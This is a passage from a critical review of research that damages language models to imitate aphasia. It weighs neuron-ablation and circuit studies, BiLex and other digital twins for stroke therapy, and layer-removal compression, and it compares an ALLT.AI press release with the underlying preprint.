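| Source of the neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

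This is a double dissociation, and it is more convincing than one based on two patients. All six models showed the pattern, and it also appeared when the researchers set the neurons to zero or to their average values. They also compared the sets of neurons directly and found that the sets overlapped by 12.9% between tasks of the same kind and 3.0% between tasks of different kinds. Plaut's objection has less force here because the researchers didn't have to infer separate parts from the errors alone. Still, a 20% loss means the models kept most of their accuracy on language tasks, so these neurons aren't the whole language system.

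The important neurons for all four kinds of task were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early ones. Adding noise to a random share of a middle layer would therefore affect neurons important for language, arithmetic and social reasoning. If LLaVA is organised similarly, which nobody has tested, the South Carolina team's lesions were too broad to separate language from other abilities.

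Yang and colleagues also tried more selective damage, which matched about as many patients as random damage did and led to the same best setting for 264 of the 278. But the comparison wasn't very demanding. The best settings often involved 60% or more of a layer, and if 70% of the units are selected, a random 70% will include, on average, 70% of them. The researchers had also selected units that responded differently to different pictures, which isn't the same as responding to language.

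AlKhamissi has suggested a better experiment for models that take both text and images. Researchers would remove the language units and see whether the model could still identify objects and solve mathematical problems.

### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one operation. A well-known example helps a model continue a repeated phrase. When a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway", one attention head marks "Dalloway" as the word that followed "Mrs". When the model reaches "Mrs" again, a second head uses the mark to find "Dalloway" and raises its probability. This explanation covers which components take part, what information passes between them and in what order.

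Researchers can also test whether such an explanation is sufficient. They leave the circuit alone, replace the values everywhere else with values from other prompts, and check whether the model still does the task. A layer-by-layer lesion study has no equivalent test.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make poor building blocks for circuits. IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, gives the example of a neuron that responds to bananas, yellow objects and tropical countries. Researchers at Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion therefore built circuits from more specific features, and developed a way to find thousands of these circuits automatically.

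In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model answers a particular prompt. The researchers work with a simplified copy of the model, so they have to change the features in the original and check that its answer changes as predicted. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found evidence that it represents some ideas in a form the languages share. Chris Olah, who led the research, hopes to move from explaining such "tiny circuits" to explaining the model's entire computation.

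The three kinds of experiment support quite different conclusions:

| What researchers alter | Example | What a clear result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights within one layer | Fridriksson and colleagues | How errors change with the damaged layer |
| Selected units | Han and colleagues | That some abilities depend on these units much more than others do |
| Features and their connections | Attribution graphs | Which steps lead to a particular answer |

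Even the smallest lesion in the South Carolina study covers 512 units, or roughly 30 million weights if the noise goes into every part of the layer. The team didn't identify which of these mattered, what they computed or how they worked together. The study therefore provides a coarse map of how errors on two language tests depend on which layer is damaged, rather than a map of the model's language circuits. Parts of this coarse map conflict with the university's own follow-up.

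### Using patients to check claims about models

Fridriksson and colleagues could reply that circuit researchers still lack an independent standard. This is partly right. Clinicians developed naming tests and error types long before transformers existed, so nobody could have designed them to favour a particular interpretability method. These measures are also more sensitive to how language fails than a benchmark that only counts correct answers.

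But a claim like "the middle layers encode meaning" is about a transformer, and testing it against patient data can give the wrong answer. If the claim is true, the layers might still represent meaning so differently from a brain that damaging them leaves the model unable to answer at all. The South Carolina method would count this as evidence against the claim. If the claim is false, damage might still produce "goat" for "sheep", only because mild damage in many places leads to near misses. The equations would convert those semantic errors into predicted ventral damage, which would wrongly support the claim.

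Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. The team could do this fairly easily with the naming network that Dell's group built in the 1990s, which has known levels for meanings, words and sounds. The researchers could damage the connections at one level, run the resulting errors through their procedure, and see whether it identifies the right level. If it can't do this for a network with three known levels, there's little reason to trust it with 40 unknown ones. This might be difficult, because Hinton and Shallice found that damage almost anywhere produced every type of error.

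The preprint's reverse test, described earlier, is meant to detect a brain-like organisation by checking whether patients with semantic and phonological problems match damage in different layers. As proposed, the test has a flaw. If the researchers use naming errors both to identify semantic problems and to match patients to models, patients who make semantic errors will match whichever layers produce semantic errors when damaged, even if those layers have nothing else in common with the patients' brains. Adding brain scans doesn't solve the problem, because errors predict both the matched layer and, to some extent, the location of the stroke. Layers will therefore tend to correspond to brain regions even if they have no further connection.

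The follow-up has already done the matching part of this test, but it did not always identify a single layer for each patient. For the patient who matched damage in both layer 10 and layer 34, layer 34 fit more closely, with a distance of 0.54 compared with 6.66, but both counted as close matches. Before asking what a patient's layer means, the researchers should check whether two halves of the naming test give the same layer.

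A better experiment would match each patient to a layer by naming errors alone, then check whether the damaged model shares the patient's difficulties with written comprehension and grammar. It would also need comparison models with damage in other layers that make the same number and types of naming errors. If damage to the matched layer predicted the patient's other difficulties better than damage to those layers did, the location of the damage would matter beyond its effect on naming.

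## Proposed uses in medicine and model compression

Fridriksson and colleagues suggest two uses for their method. Clinicians could try out treatments on a damaged model that imitates a particular patient, and engineers could use the results of damaging a language model to decide which of its layers to remove. The preprint does not test a treatment or build a compressed model.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a computer model of one object or person, which people use to test changes before making them in reality. The idea comes from aerospace and manufacturing. To make a twin of someone with aphasia, researchers would find the damaged model whose errors best match that person's, simulate different therapies on it, and see which helped most. The preprint also suggests simulating thousands of virtual patients to learn who benefits from a therapy, and imitating dementia by gradually increasing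 the damage.

Yang and colleagues have taken the first step by finding damaged models with naming profiles similar to those of most of their 278 patients. They suggest on this basis that language models could serve as digital twins. But their match covers a patient's errors at one moment, and a therapist wants to know how those errors will change. A useful twin would need several other things:

- It needs a model of recovery. Nothing in the South Carolina experiments corresponds to an hour of naming practice. Researchers would have to decide which weights therapy can alter, and by how much.
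- It should resemble the patient before the stroke. Every damaged model starts as the same copy of LLaVA, whereas patients differ in age, education and the languages they speak.
- The match should be close to unique. One patient in the follow-up matched damage to either of two layers far apart. If those two models responded differently to the same therapy, the clinician wouldn't know which to believe.
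- Its predictions have to be right for real patients, and better than a forecast from simpler information such as the severity of the aphasia.

Fridriksson and colleagues accept part of the last point and say that researchers should check the twins against the outcomes of patients held out from the fitting. They also suggest adding lesion maps and treatment histories to the matching, which might help make it unique.

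### BiLex

BiLex, a model from Boston University and the University of Texas at Austin, already has most of these parts. It addresses the question of which language to use in therapy when someone who speaks Spanish and English has a stroke. At present, the choice often depends on which language the clinician speaks.

The model is small, and its designers built it for this purpose. *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models* (Grasemann, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that has a vocabulary of 638 nouns. It has three maps, or grids of artificial neurons: one for word meanings, one for the sounds of Spanish words, and one for the sounds of English words. Training places similar words close together on each map and strengthens the connections between neurons that are active at the same time. To name something, the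 model activates a meaning, passes the activation to one of the sound maps, and selects the most active word there.

The researchers made a twin of each patient in three steps:

1. Train a model on the mixture of Spanish and English that the patient had been exposed to before the stroke.
2. Delete neurons from the meaning map until the model scores as badly as the patient on a test of meaning (does a pyramid go with a palm tree or a fir tree?). Then delete neurons from the word maps until the naming scores match in both languages.
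3. Retrain the damaged model on 30 words in one language, imitating the patient's therapy, and test its naming after every session.

The second step is an advantage over the South Carolina method because a separate test measures the damage to meaning, so the researchers don't have to infer everything from naming errors.

The study used records from 13 patients who received 7 to 18 sessions of therapy. Six settings, such as the speed of learning, controlled the retraining. The team fitted these settings to 12 patients at a time and used them to predict the thirteenth patient's response. From the fourth session on, the simulations accounted for between 54% and 82% of the variation between patients in the treated language. They were also more accurate than a forecast based on the patient's starting score and the number of sessions. Predictions for the untreated language were weaker and usually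 too pessimistic, but only three patients clearly improved in that language, so the team had little data on improvement to use.

A model that matches a patient's symptoms can still mispredict their progress. To reproduce two other patients' scores, the researchers had to delete almost all the neurons in one map. The models then predicted no progress, although both patients made some.

### The BiLex trial

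The team then tested BiLex in a randomised, double-blind trial with 48 patients. Half had therapy in the language their twin recommended, and half in their other language. *Telerehabilitation for Word Retrieval Deficits in Bilinguals With Aphasia*, which describes the design, defines success as greater improvement in the patients treated in the recommended language.

Everyone in the trial improved, but there was no clear difference between the groups, according to Galvin in *BU Researchers Use “Digital Twins” to Predict Language Recovery After Stroke*. Swathi Kiran, who led the trial, says in Boston University's *How AI is unlocking new paths to recovery for bilingual aphasia patients* that the simulations captured differences between smaller groups, divided by language history and severity. In *Gaining Insight into Brain Damage and Rehabilitation through Digital Twins*, Miikkulainen and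 Kiran (2026) report that the choice of language made a significant difference for patients with mild impairment and sufficient competence, and they call the approach promising.

That may be right, since the choice of language can hardly matter to someone who improves very little in either. But subgroups of 48 people are small, and the team seems to have looked at them only after the main comparison found no effect. A new trial would have to name the subgroup in advance to test this.

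BiLex predicted improvement well in 2021 but then failed to choose the better language for therapy, which is a different task. A model could make very accurate forecasts by predicting a gain of eight words for every mildly affected patient and two for every severely affected one. It would still be useless for choosing a therapy, because its forecast would be the same whichever language the therapist used. Anyone who builds a twin from a language model will face the same problem.

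Miikkulainen and Kiran doubt that models like LLaVA can be twins of individual patients. They argue that there is too little data on impaired language to train such models, that it's unclear how to damage them in a way that corresponds to a brain lesion, and that their training doesn't follow the course of a person's life. The last two objections apply to the South Carolina team's work, but the first hardly does, because the team damages a healthy model instead of training one on patients' errors.

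BiLex also has limitations. In October 2026, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, in *Modeling bilingual naming performance through laterally-connected SOMs*, added competition between the neurons within each map, so that the model can now run out of time and give no answer. They have not yet damaged this version, but they compared it with healthy bilinguals. Only one group was large enough for statistical tests, and it consisted of 12 people who had learned Spanish first and English before the age of 15. The model named 68% of the items correctly in Spanish, close to the group's 63%, but only 55% in English, compared with the group's 75%. It also made too many sound errors, unlike the damaged LLaVA, which makes too few.

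### Simpler forecasts

Fridriksson and Newman-Norlund also co-authored *Digital Twin Model of Treatment Outcomes in Post-Stroke Aphasia* (Busby, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a digital twin that contains no language model. It used a regression to predict the naming scores of 106 people during a trial of aphasia therapy from their earlier naming scores, age, health and brain scans. The regression explained 58% of the variation in the final scores. Busby and colleagues call this the first use of a digital twin for aphasia recovery, but BiLex seems to contradict that claim.

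Earlier naming scores were the strongest predictor, and they might have predicted as well on their own. The standard deviation was 22.9 for starting scores and 16.1 for changes during the trial. If the two were unrelated and on the same scale, adding the average gain to everyone's starting score would explain about 67% of the variation in final scores. This rough calculation shows why a comparison with earlier scores alone was necessary.

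In the team's regression, a hypothetical 10% reduction in a patient's body mass index raised the predicted score by about 1.5 points, but this doesn't establish that losing weight would help anyone find words. The paper's statement that health factors explain 25% of the variance in treatment gains is wrong as written. Busby and colleagues got that figure by dividing predicted changes in score by the average gain of eight points, which doesn't give a share of variance.

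Research on Alzheimer's disease has got further. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a digital twin trained on 1,909 people from the placebo groups of 28 trials. It predicts how individuals will change over 18 months with only modest accuracy. Researchers use it to adjust the statistics in trials, and companies' own re-analyses suggest that this could reduce the number of participants by 9–15%. But a much simpler method, which looks up similar past patients, saved about as much.

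### Retraining after damage

A twin made from a language model would need a way to recover. *Enhancing Language Assessment and Rehabilitation* describes long-term recovery as a gradual re-optimisation of the systems that remain after damage, which in a neural network means further training.

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (1996), Plaut damaged a small network that mapped the spellings of words to their meanings, retrained it on some of the words, and checked whether the others improved too. When the damage was close to the meanings, the network relearned quickly and the other words also improved, but they improved very little when the damage was close to the spellings.

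In a second simulation, Plaut found that retraining on unusual members of a category improved performance on untreated words more than retraining on typical members did. For birds, this would mean practising "penguin" before "robin". This is surprising because a therapist might well start with the easy words. Kiran and Cynthia Thompson later found a similar effect in a small group of patients. A digital twin should be able to produce predictions of this kind, and Plaut's network produced one without imitating any individual patient.

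The mixture-of-experts study from 2025 is the closest equivalent with a language model. Wang and colleagues kept the damaged experts fixed and trained the healthy ones on written everyday conversations, as a stand-in for conversational therapy. In a separate test, they trained them on the same kind of items as the test itself, holding back 30% for the evaluation:

| | Damaged | Retrained on conversations | Intact | Retrained on test-like items |
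|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (accuracy) | 57.4% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 98.9% |
| Meaning (correlation) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Conversations restored about 44% of the lost performance on grammar and 25% on meaning, so the recovery of over 40% mentioned in the paper's summary is true only of grammar. The results in the last column shouldn't count as recovery, because a model that scores far higher than it did before the damage has learned the test.

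Even the gains from conversation are hard to interpret without retraining an undamaged copy on the same material. If that copy also improved, part of the gain would not come from repairing damage. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare the model's progress with any patient's, so we don't know whether the model and patients recover at similar rates or in a similar order.

### Choosing which layers to remove

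Removing layers makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Each of Vicuna's 40 layers holds roughly 0.3 billion weights, so removing five would shrink the model by about 12%. To find layers the model can do without, Fridriksson and colleagues propose looking for those that cause few errors when damaged to varying degrees, and whose predicted brain lesions don't correspond to patients' lesions. They suggest that early layers might qualify and that middle layers should be kept.

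Engineers usually judge a smaller model by its benchmark scores, which can fail to show damage. The preprint cites studies led by Gromov and by Men in which models kept their scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, after losing 40% of their layers, even though they got worse at predicting the next token as more layers were removed.

That is a good reason to distrust a single benchmark, but picture naming is even narrower. A compressed model might still name all 175 pictures after losing the ability to follow an argument or write a program. Measuring next-token prediction did detect the missing layers, and it requires no patient data.

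The comparison with brain lesions is also least available for the layers that seem safest to remove. The South Carolina team discards any damaged model that makes errors on less than 2% of the items, so the least harmful damage never gets a predicted lesion. Engineers would have to choose among those layers by counting errors, as they could with any test. If damage to a layer causes many errors, a poor match with patients is no reason to remove it, because a layer can be essential to a transformer even if damaging it produces a pattern of errors seen in no patient.

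The preprint and the follow-up also differ on the early layers, so an engineer who relied on the preprint might remove the layers that the follow-up found most vulnerable. Gromov's group removed deeper layers and then briefly retrained what was left, an approach that fits the follow-up's findings much better.

A model might also tolerate losing a layer but not strong noise in it, and damaging one layer at a time can't show which layers compensate for each other. Noise may be a better guide to quantization, which the preprint also mentions. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, and the rounding adds a small error to each one, though usually in every layer at once.

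Researchers could test the proposal with fairly few resources by removing the same number of layers from three copies of a model. They would choose the layers by naming errors in the first copy, by similarity to patients' lesions in the second, and by an existing method in the third. If the second copy didn't do best on next-token prediction and a wide range of tasks, the brain data would have added nothing.

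### Patents and the press release

Fridriksson and his co-author Jeff Charney have stakes in ALLT.AI and declare an interest in a second company, NXTLLM. Both companies hold patents related to BLUM. Fridriksson is ALLT.AI's chief executive and chief scientific officer, and Charney, a former marketing executive, is its president. A US patent (US-10916348-B2) already covers the step from symptoms to lesions, but the application of 3 February 2026 is provisional. It reserves a filing date, but the patent office doesn't examine it, and it lapses after a year unless a full application follows.

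Two weeks after that filing, *ALLT.AI Publishes First-Ever Study Using Brain Lesion Data* introduced BLUM as a "patented" framework. Near the end, the same press release gives the patent for the BLUM pipeline as pending. It differs from the preprint on the science too:

| | Press release | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 410 | 214 for naming, 184 for sentences |
| Status of BLUM | "now validated" | proof of concept, with one model and two tasks |
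| Dorsal and ventral streams | the model matched them without explicit training on them | the match may come from the patient data |
| Errors of sound | correspond to dorsal damage | also much rarer than in patients |

The third row is the most misleading, because the press release leaves out the preprint's own caveat.

The company's account of compression also omits a safeguard in the preprint, where a layer is a candidate for removal only if damaging it does little harm. In its press release, the company proposes to identify the essential parts by whether damaging them produces human-like errors, so an essential part could count as dispensable if damaging it produces other kinds of errors. The company is more careful about the benefits, saying only that compression "could" save energy and money and that researchers "could" simulate patients.

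ALLT.AI is looking for partners. The press release lists proprietary datasets among ALLT.AI's strengths and says competitors would need more than a decade to replicate them. According to the preprint, the lesion data can't be made public because of patient privacy, but qualified researchers can get them under a data use agreement. Outside groups will need this access to run the controls that the main result still lacks.
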